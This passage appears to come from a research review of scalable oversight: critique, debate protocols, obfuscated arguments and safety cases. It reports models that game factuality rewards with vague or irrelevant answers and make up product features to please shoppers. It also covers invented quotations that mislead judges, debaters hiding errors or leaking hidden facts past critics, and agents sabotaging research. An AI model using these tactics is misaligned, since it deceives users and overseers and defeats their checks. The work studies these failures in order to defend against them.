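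The researchers took a single summary from the model as the baseline. To measure recognition, they sampled two summaries and kept the one that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. To measure explanation, they had the model write a critique of each summary, asked a person how valid and serious each critique was, and kept the summary with the less serious one. If recognition selects better summaries than explanation does, the model has information about flaws that its critiques do not convey.

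The models were better at recognition than explanation on summaries, and the difference was about the same for small and large models. They were also better at recognition on a logic puzzle that requires finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, they were better at explanation. The researchers suspected this was because a program with access to the correct answers checked each critique in those tasks, which helped with explanation but not recognition.

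The method combines recognition with a measure of how the selected summaries compare, so it shows that some information is missing from the critiques but not which flaws they leave out. The models may also have recognised something other than flaws. For example, a model might identify a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries are often poor. That would help it choose between summaries without giving it a flaw to explain.

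Even so, a flaw that the model recognises but does not explain is more worrying than one it fails to notice. Mistakes that the model cannot distinguish from sound work appear more or less at random, but training can reinforce mistakes that it can distinguish. Suppose a model that writes trial reports can recognise two kinds of statistical error, but can explain only the first to a judge. Reports with the first error lose reward when the critic describes it. Reports with the second keep their reward, and if the error makes the results look better, they get more reward than honest reports. The generator can then learn to make the second error whenever it is useful. The model contains the information needed to prevent this, but the critic does not convey it to the judge.

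Saunders and colleagues describe how the same danger arises in training. If a model can produce a good answer but cannot always explain why a worse one is worse, its critiques do not discourage the worse answer. Further training against those critiques then favours answers that look good to people but are not. Making the model more capable does not solve this if its ability to recognise flaws grows as fast as its ability to explain them, as happened with the summaries.

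The model's own estimate of whether an answer is flawed might be a simpler source of reward than critiques, but that estimate also comes from human labels. If nobody knows about a common type of security hole, people will label programs that contain it as safe, and a model trained on those labels will too. A critic could still describe the hole, because people can confirm it once they see it. Critiques can therefore reveal some flaws that the estimate misses, though the estimate can also reflect flaws that the critiques leave out.

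Saunders and colleagues also used critiques to select from larger sets of summaries. Choosing the best of four worked better than choosing the best of two, but choosing the best of eight may have worked worse than choosing the best of four. The data were noisy, and even choosing the best of eight applies far less selection than reinforcement learning does. They concluded that their critiques were not a robust way to tell good answers from bad.

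If the critic cannot show the judge what is wrong, a flawed answer earns the same reward as a sound one, no matter how capable the critic is or how hard it looked for the flaw. Better explanations can help with flaws that the critic can identify, but not with errors that no critic can feasibly locate.

### Criticising the criticism

When a judge cannot assess a critique, a second critic might criticise the critique. This helps only if each step is easier than the one before, a hypothesis that Wen and colleagues tested. Under their unusual definition of a critique, the critic reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A critique of a critique does the same with two critiques, with the earlier answers still available.

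In the first run of the experiment, 32 university graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, in five sets of 64. On school mathematics, they were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% when they compared two answers, and 91% when they compared two critiques. On an English examination, the figures were 49%, 58% and 61%. The graduates became more confident at the higher levels of critique, and in most subjects they also worked faster.

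Accuracy would probably rise even if no step were easier than another, because each level draws on more people's work. The researchers estimate that one critique of a critique takes as much total effort as five separate answers, so they compared it with majority votes that used the same effort. It was 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than a vote over first answers, and 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote over critiques. In a set of 64 questions, each question is worth about 1.6 points, so a 4-point advantage amounts to two or three questions. The results support comparing answers over answering alone, but give little reason to think the second level of critique adds much beyond the effect of the extra work.

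In a second experiment, the model was better at the task than the people supervising it, which is closer to the situation that worries AI developers. On hard mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, 63%. People who read two of the model's answers were right 69% of the time. Reading two of its critiques as well raised this to 70%, but adding a further level of critique lowered it to 66%. The researchers tested four combinations of exam and model, and in three of them accuracy was lower at the third level than at the second.

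The choice of questions probably made supervision look easier than it would be in practice. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because these would not show any difference between the levels. But a model's answers and critiques are most likely to share an error on the questions it always gets wrong, and a human judge most needs independent criticism on those questions.

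When models took over every role, critiques and critiques of critiques mostly failed to beat the first answers. Critics have improved a great deal since these models appeared, so this result should not count heavily against the idea. Even with better models, the experiments would show only how well people and models settle disputes about questions with one right answer, because every question had an answer key.

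### Judging work without checkable errors

The TASTE experiment is a harder test of the claim that checking work is easier than producing it, because safety research proposals have no answer key. Baig and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

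When one researcher's first scores favored one proposal over another for the same question, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% when the benchmark's creators kept only the judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. They compared each researcher with the members of a different pair, so partners could not have raised this figure by persuading each other. For the final set of 92 comparisons, they also required a difference of at least two points between the scores, which raised estimated agreement to 77%, the figure used as the human standard.

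Fable 5 had the highest score of any model, 60%, but needed the most reasoning effort to reach it and scored 48% at low effort. Chance could explain the scores of all the other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little.

Some of the errors were unrelated to research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. A generator trained on such verdicts could earn reward by restating the question more often, without improving the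 research.

TASTE measures agreement with particular researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would lead to better work. One commenter on the post by Baig and colleagues calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. For example, the models could not search the web. This is a fair criticism of TASTE as a measure of what models can do at their best, but a judge in training has to score thousands of outputs and may not get ten minutes for each.

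The earlier paper *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* used citations instead of expert opinion as the standard. Models such as GPT 5.1 ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning from descriptions of their core ideas, and the test compared these rankings with how quickly the papers had gathered citations. The models did not show exceptional judgment. Citations are also a questionable standard, since they depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper.

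Models do much better at research when they can see results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce failures such as deception in other models. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and measured the effect on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Yet Opus 4.8 was one of the models whose scores were indistinguishable from chance on TASTE, which tests whether models can predict which written proposals experts will prefer.

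*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar strength in experimental design. Models chose a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same score, although the margin of error was wide. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly did not choose better questions.

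These tests show that the ease of checking depends on what the checker can observe. A generator that runs an experiment learns whether its idea worked, while a judge who reads the proposal beforehand has to predict the outcome and decide whether it would matter. Checking may then be harder than producing the work, and a critic has no simple way to overcome this disadvantage. However, the tests use different tasks and standards, so they do not prove that producing research is easier than judging it.

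A critic can still help with parts of the work. In the discussions for TASTE, some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and a partner could settle these by pointing to the passage. Others were about how well a technique would work, which the text of the proposal couldn't settle. Saunders and colleagues anticipated this difficulty with the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan may require answers to complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Breaking the problem into critiques then gives the judge a series of questions that are no easier than the first.

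## Flaws that no critic can locate

A critic can know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where the error is. For example, an auditor with an independent record of a company's final balance can be sure that a ten-thousand-page ledger with a different total contains a mistake, but can't name the page if reading the whole ledger would take too long. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters can deliberately put their opponents in this position by making arguments that contain an error neither side can feasibly locate. These "obfuscated arguments" are the most serious theoretical objection to treating survival under criticism as a sign of quality, and they undermine a mathematical result that had made debate look very powerful.

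### What debate could settle in principle

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, the two agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration. If the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only a few of the possible arguments, but if both agents chose their best replies, those few are evidence of how the other arguments would have gone.

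To work out how much debate extends what a judge can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Proposed answers and critiques extend what the program can settle, as they do for a human judge, and each further reply may extend it again. With a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every question in the class PSPACE.

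PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program can try every possible continuation one after another, reusing the same memory each time, though this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The halving method that debaters can use to check a long sum also lets a weak judge supervise this kind of computation, such as a count of prime numbers. Suppose the generator claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must also state how many are below 8. It correctly says four, which leaves three for the range from 8 to 15, where there are really two. The critic picks that range. The generator then claims one prime from 8 to 11, which is right, and therefore two from 12 to 15, which is wrong. Two more rounds reduce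 the dispute to whether 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is three times five. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so a critic who picks a half with a false count each time will reach the error. For 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, about 10<sup>30</sup>, this takes only 100 rounds.

The hard part is picking the right half. For numbers up to 2<sup>n</sup>, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, which is about 10<sup>15</sup> for n = 100 and 10<sup>30</sup> for n = 200. The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning both agents always find their best move, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

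The experiment in "AI safety via debate" mostly avoided this difficulty. Two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the agents revealed in turn. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. This supports the idea that honest agents have an advantage when they can see the evidence against a lie. The honest agent could find that evidence here because it saw the whole picture and could simulate thousands of continuations before each move.

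A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), keeps the assumption of unlimited computing power and examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. In its method, the generator writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the critic gives the address of one faulty step. The judge reads the address, that step's result and its two inputs. This comes to 23 bits for a computation with a million steps (20 for the address and three for the values) and 43 bits for one with a trillion.

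Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because it allows the program a fixed hint for each question length. The judge cannot read far fewer bits, because then some part of the question could never affect the verdict. The result is encouraging because it suggests that human supervisors would need to read little. But the critic still has to find the faulty step, and the work leaves open what happens when debaters have limited computing power.

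### One false claim among a hundred

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a test of careful reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not work out the answer themselves. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from avoiding questions or shifting the meaning of their words. Even then, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find.

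The construction starts with a false conclusion, F. The debater chooses a related statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither side can easily confirm. The debater then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these claims would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The opponent may be certain that F is false, but cannot say which claim is wrong without knowing whether A is true.

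The debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes the claims

B ⇒ A  and  (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

where the arrow means "if … then". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. A similar split of the second original claim gives four claims in total, of which one is false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, still with a single false one, and someone who picks a claim at random has less than a 1% chance of finding it. The physics arguments were less formal, but the debaters followed the same recipe, choosing sub-claims that sounded like ones an honest person would make.

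In training, the critic's chance of finding the error determines the reward. Suppose a generator supports a wrong answer with 100 claims, all of which must be true for the answer to follow, and one is false. The critic knows that the answer is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but doesn't know which claim is false. If it can have one claim checked, it catches the error 1% of the time, so the wrong answer keeps its full reward in 99 debates out of 100. With five checks the critic succeeds 5% of the time, and it needs 50 for an even chance. If each claim rests on another 100 claims with the same structure, and the critic can follow only one path through both levels, it finds the error once in 10,000 debates.

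If the judge distrusts every answer that rests on 100 claims, it may distrust correct answers too, because a correct answer may need an argument with 100 true claims. A mistaken or dishonest critic can object to this sound argument in the same way that an honest critic objects to a flawed one, by saying that there must be an error somewhere but that it can't say where. Any claim the judge checks will be true in the sound argument and almost certainly true in the flawed one.

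Checking a few claims barely helps a judge tell a sound argument from a flawed one. If the judge initially thinks the two are equally likely, one check that finds no error lowers the probability that the argument is flawed from 50% to 49.7%. Five such checks lower it to 48.7%, and 50 lower it to 33%. A judge who always believes the critic will reject the sound argument, but one who requires the critic to point to a specific error will usually accept the flawed one.

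Sometimes an honest debater can show the judge that the two arguments differ. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test can prove that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows this is wrong, but could not reliably say which range to search without factoring the number, which is believed to be extremely hard. But the judge might see that the proof behind the test is short enough to check, while the search through the two ranges is not. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would be a real problem for debate.

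The honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments were long too, and writing out less than half of one took around 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

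A commenter proposed a second debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind, but that debate may fail for the same reason as the first. Experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, a proof in steps that a layperson could verify. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out badly, but have no argument for this that a layperson could follow.

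Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable for two kinds of argument: those short enough that random checks would probably find an error, and those that stay valid unless many of their claims are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters with polynomial computing power can no longer settle everything in PSPACE, only problems in the much smaller class MA. For these problems, one side can write out a complete proof of polynomial length, and the judge can check it using random choices. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, has much the same limit. It works for debaters with realistic computing power, but the generator has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

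### Betting on probabilities

In ordinary debate, the critic loses if it cannot locate the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift this burden to the generator. The generator acts as a prover, which supports its answer with sub-claims. The critic acts as an estimator, which gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. To gain from a sub-claim, the prover has to predict whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. A debate proceeds as follows:

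1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small initial reward that is larger when this estimate supports its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. The bet pays according to the difference between the first estimate and what the new ones imply.
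4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the second and third steps repeat for that claim.
5. At the lowest level, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover's last bet pays according to the difference between the human's verdict and the estimate.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later bets have higher stakes than earlier ones.

In the earlier example of a wrong answer with one false claim among 100, the estimator can give the answer a probability of zero and state that exactly one claim is false, with an equal chance for each. It then gives every individual claim a 99% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing from its first bet. Next, the prover has to choose a claim and bet against the 99%. If it bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Since 99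 of the 100 claims are true, its average gain is zero. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the error, as long as its probabilities reflect its uncertainty about where the error is.

The main theorem has two parts. Soundness limits what a prover can earn by giving wrong answers. For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to

payoff ≤ (share of answers that are correct) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

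where d is the number of levels in the debate, ρ is a measure of how delicate an argument the protocol will tolerate, and η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. Completeness guarantees that a prover with correct answers and suitable arguments can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. A prover that is right 70% of the time can thus earn at most 70% of that amount, plus η, so it can gain by becoming more accurate.

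Soundness holds even for obfuscated arguments, and the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, up to a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10<sup>90</sup> for 100. A real debate would therefore have to divide 100 sub-claims over several levels, with only a few at each.

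Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good, small enough estimator exists, but they don't give a practical way to train one. Their proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in a real case, and they acknowledge that this procedure cannot be run. Training would have to find an estimator from the rewards alone. The guarantee also assumes that the estimator adapts to the prover's current strategy, so they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

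### Why the protocol rejects some true claims

Completeness requires a stable argument, which means that small errors about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. In symbols, an argument is ρ-stable if

error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any sub-claim

where each error is the probability of getting that claim wrong.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies of it are sound and report a benefit. If 60 of 90 studies support the drug, at least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support it, one wrong study would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 50. For the argument in which all 100 claims must be true, ρ is 100.

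The last of these shows what goes wrong for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 claims are true, but the estimator still gives the answer a probability of zero and each claim 99%. The estimator is completely wrong about the answer, but the prover can only choose one of the claims, where the error is one percentage point. The prover bets that 99% is too low and gains 0.01. If ρ were 4, a correct prover with a stable argument would be guaranteed at least 1/16, or about 0.06, in a debate with one level of sub-claims. The honest prover gains much less than this, so the protocol rejects its true claim along with the false ones.

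Many important claims have this structure. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails. A program is secure only if every part that handles untrusted input is secure, so a single flaw, such as the symbolic link in the file function, makes it insecure. In these cases a correct answer may receive no more reward than a wrong one, and training gives the generator little incentive to find the correct one.

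The restriction can also help, because it rewards a prover for choosing a stable argument when one exists. A programmer who cannot prove that some code is correct might provide many overlapping tests, so that the argument does not depend on any single test. For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can verify, and using their protocol for less precise sub-claims. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgments all being exactly right. That is reasonable, but some true conclusions do depend on such judgments, and nobody yet knows what share of practical questions have stable arguments.

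A 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one sub-claim is given others. This led to a mistake in its main theorem, which was found by three researchers who later became co-authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, instead limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability.

### A limit on what checking can achieve

The prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, removes both weaknesses. Its protocol covers the same class of stable arguments, but it works for each individual question and gives each side an honest strategy that works against any opponent.

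The critic's task is also simpler. The generator lists its sub-claims and states which are true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, using fractional block sensitivity, which is mathematically equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit, the generator loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

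In the example of the 90 studies, the critic would choose at random among the 60 that supposedly support the drug, without having to understand any of them. If the conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 claims are false, so the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one. In general, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom of the debate with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this is 1/64, and about 300 repeated debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. By contrast, if there were 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million human judgments.

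Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. With m verdicts, the chance of accepting a sound argument and the chance of accepting some flawed one of the same shape differ by at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. For a single level of 100 claims that must all be true, five verdicts give a difference of at most five percentage points. This matches the 5% success rate of the critic who checks five claims at random, so cleverer rules for choosing which claims to check would not help.

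The limit does not apply to a critic with knowledge of where the error is likely to be. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the generator. Another option is to drop the black-box assumption. In some classical results, a verifier gains a great deal from access to a computation's internal structure, but for human judgment this would mean something like reading the code of a person's mind. Li and colleagues consider that implausible, though they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

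Stability may make the second debater unnecessary in some cases. Li and colleagues describe another 2026 result, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, in which a single prover can convince a verifier if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments. The single-prover protocol needs a fixed description of the whole computation in advance, while Li and colleagues' protocol lets the debaters work out the argument as they go.

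### Correct arguments with another purpose

All of these protocols assume that the debaters want only to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The generator can prove in many ways that it is, and chooses evidence that also suggests poor maintenance. The verdict is correct and each piece of evidence may be accurate, but the judge is left with a belief about maintenance that nobody had asked the debaters to examine.

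Holland and colleagues base their mathematical analysis on doubly-efficient debate about a computation that involves chance. At each step, the generator reports the probability of the next result, and the critic can stop the debate if its own estimate differs too much. The generator also knows a hidden fact with two possible values. It raises all its probabilities slightly for one value and lowers them slightly for the other. If the change is small enough, the critic will almost never object, and the generator's chance of winning hardly changes. But the record of the debate gradually reveals the hidden fact.

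The amount revealed grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the change, until the whole fact is revealed. In the protocol's least sensitive setting, the theorem covers changes of up to 1/2,400. With changes of that size, the generator would need about six million steps to reveal most of the fact, ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify. The threat is therefore greatest in very long interactions.

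Unlike the false claim among 100, this flaw involves no single report inaccurate enough to count as an error, so the critic has to look at the pattern across reports. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge the average deviation over a window of recent steps. In the same setting, a critic using a window of 10,000 steps would catch a constant bias of 1/15,000. A generator that defends a true claim without bias still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The method requires the judge to check more steps, and it works against a steady bias but not against every way of conveying information through a correct argument.

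### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that this stays true after deployment, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

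Obfuscated arguments threaten the second of these claims. Buhl and colleagues compare real debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and has a simulated human judge each branch. That process would take far too much computation to run, but they assume it would usually find the truth. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by exploring a single branch. If a generator can win with an obfuscated argument, debate would miss a false claim that the full exploration would find. More training does not help in that case, because a generator that gets better at the game may produce more such arguments.

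The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished at the time, to prevent this, so the agent's usefulness also depends on stability. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to show that research questions have stable arguments, and left the space for that evidence blank. They expected the protocol to give no answer to an unstable question, which would be safe but useless to the company. They also suspected that judgments about which research is promising might be hard to defend step by step, even when the argument is stable. The developers would also need reliable human verdicts and evidence that the agent was not deliberately avoiding good strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case along these lines.

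How urgent the problem is depends partly on whether training leads models to produce obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is likely in some settings, and cite the physics debates, in which people assigned to defend a wrong answer were able to build such arguments. A model would have to learn to produce them through reward, which it could do without understanding the tactic. But the physics debates involved no training, so they are not evidence of how often this would happen.

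An obfuscated argument would be hard to recognise. When a wrong answer survives in an experiment with known answers, the critic may just have overlooked an error that a better critic would find. To show that the argument was obfuscated, researchers would need evidence that critics still could not locate the error after learning that the answer was wrong and getting much more time to search. Models may also have less need for such arguments when the rules of a debate are loose. In free-form debates, Barnes and Christiano found it less clear that obfuscated arguments helped dishonest debaters, who could already use ambiguous wording or draw attention away from their weakest points.

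## Outputs that escape criticism by being vague, long or persuasive

An answer can survive criticism by simpler means than an obfuscated argument. It can claim very little, skip the steps that would reveal a mistake, be too long for the critic to read, depend on facts the judge does not have, or simply sound authoritative. A critic with more time, more information or wider grounds for objection would catch most of these flaws, so they are a less fundamental problem than an error nobody can feasibly locate. But a model can learn them more easily in training, because ordinary human writing is full of them.

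### Claiming little, or little that matters

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from the model GPT-4o-mini: "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." The sentence names no study or result, so a critic has nothing to refute.

Rewards for accuracy can encourage this kind of answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used software that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one with a web search. If the reward is the share of claims that hold up, an answer with one true claim earns as much as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to get right. The model learned to write shorter answers with less detail. If the reward also counts the number of true claims, the model can earn it with true claims that don't answer the question. When the researchers asked an early version of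 the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A critic that looked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

In the main experiments, rewarding accuracy alone raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 70%. But GPT-4o, an outside judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for the number of supported claims raised accuracy to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. When the researchers replaced that bonus with one for beating a reference answer in a judge's comparison, accuracy was 68% and the preference rate 54%. This check on overall quality lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with rewarding accuracy alone, so irrelevance seems fairly easy to discourage when the reward covers it.

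Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained one small model with this method and four others, and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. They used only a tenth of the original training for this method, so their finding does not refute the earlier result. Still, 36% of the biographies the model wrote after this training contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. After training with another method, designed for short questions, the model gave one-word answers when asked for long answers.

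Models can also learn to decline. One of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model that expects to be right with probability p earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

by answering, which beats the point for declining only if p is above two-thirds. Declining is often the honest response to a hard question. But Amatya and colleagues found that the trained model declined most questions in a test of short factual answers, and that its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the scoring left those questions out.

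*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same drift towards brief, uninformative answers, and two attempts to stop it. Using a judge to reward answers for being more informative than the original model's did not make them more detailed, possibly because the original's long answers contained so many errors. Rewarding answers for the number of claims they made did add detail, but also increased the risk of false claims.

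### Missing steps, excess length and private knowledge

An omitted step can hide a mistake, as when the hardest part of a proof reads "a routine calculation shows that the bound holds". A critic can answer that with an obscurity claim because the gap is visible, but a gap in ordinary prose may not be. Another example from Liang and colleagues is "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", from an assistant that left out the fund's high risks. The statement can be literally true, and a reader who does not know about the risks will not notice the omission.

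A long output can escape criticism because the critic doesn't have time to check all of it. Suppose a 20-page security audit has a serious error on one page, and the critic has time to read ten pages chosen at random. The critic finds the error half the time. If the generator pads the audit to 200 pages, the critic finds it 5% of the time. Developers could restore the original odds by giving the critic ten times as much time or by limiting the audit to 20 pages, but neither measure would do much against an obfuscated argument.

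Even a short, specific falsehood can escape criticism when the judge lacks information that the generator has. Liang and colleagues studied an assistant that helped shoppers choose products in a simulated shop. The assistant could see some or all of each product's features, while the shopper saw only the price. RLHF training rewarded the assistant for satisfying the shopper. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the requested feature, it claimed that the product had the feature 12% of the time before training and 68% after. When it had no information about the feature, it made this claim 21% of the time before training and 85% after. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating. A critic that saw only what the shopper saw could not refute such a false claim, even though the full list of features would make it easy to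 do so.

An authoritative tone can have a similar effect even when the judge has the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), a model answered a question about a passage on free-to-read academic journals. It chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations that named researchers and claimed such journals would add billions to national economies. The person checking the answer agreed with it and cited the statistics as the reason.

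### Selection without intent

A generator can develop these habits without trying to hide anything. In deliberate concealment, the model represents the flaw internally and chooses its words because they will keep the judge from seeing it. In selection, padding becomes more common simply because padded audits survive more often, as happened with the page references in the accident summaries. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training favours confident assertion even if nobody wants the model to bluff. Selection can also act on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so penalising what a monitor sees there can teach concealment.

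A model may write vague, long or persuasive outputs because training rewarded them or because it is deliberately concealing flaws, and developers should respond differently in each case. If training rewarded the habit, further training with a better judge should weaken it, because the judge changes which outputs earn reward. A model that conceals flaws deliberately might adapt to the new judge, or behave well only where it expects someone to check.

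To separate lying from indifference, Liang and colleagues compared what a model asserted with the probability it assigned to the same statement in a multiple-choice test. A correlation near +1 means that the model asserts what it treats as true, and one near −1 that it systematically asserts the opposite. Near zero, its assertions have little to do with what it treats as true. They defined an index of indifference as

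1 − |correlation|

and found that training in the simulated shop raised it by about 0.29. This fits selection better than systematic lying, although the probabilities a small model gives in a multiple-choice test may not be what guides its sales advice.

Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs of concealment. This type of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. It did little better than guessing on programs from a model with ordinary reward training. A different probe might have succeeded, but the result suggests that detectors should not be tested only on models built to deceive.

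### Judges with three minutes to decide

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. The researchers knew the right answers to the reading questions and had a full set of tests for the programs, but used neither as the reward.

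For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another trained on judgments of arguments about similar passages. For the programming task, they first watched how people checked code. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

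Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges saw outputs from before and after training but didn't know which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
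|---|---|---|---|
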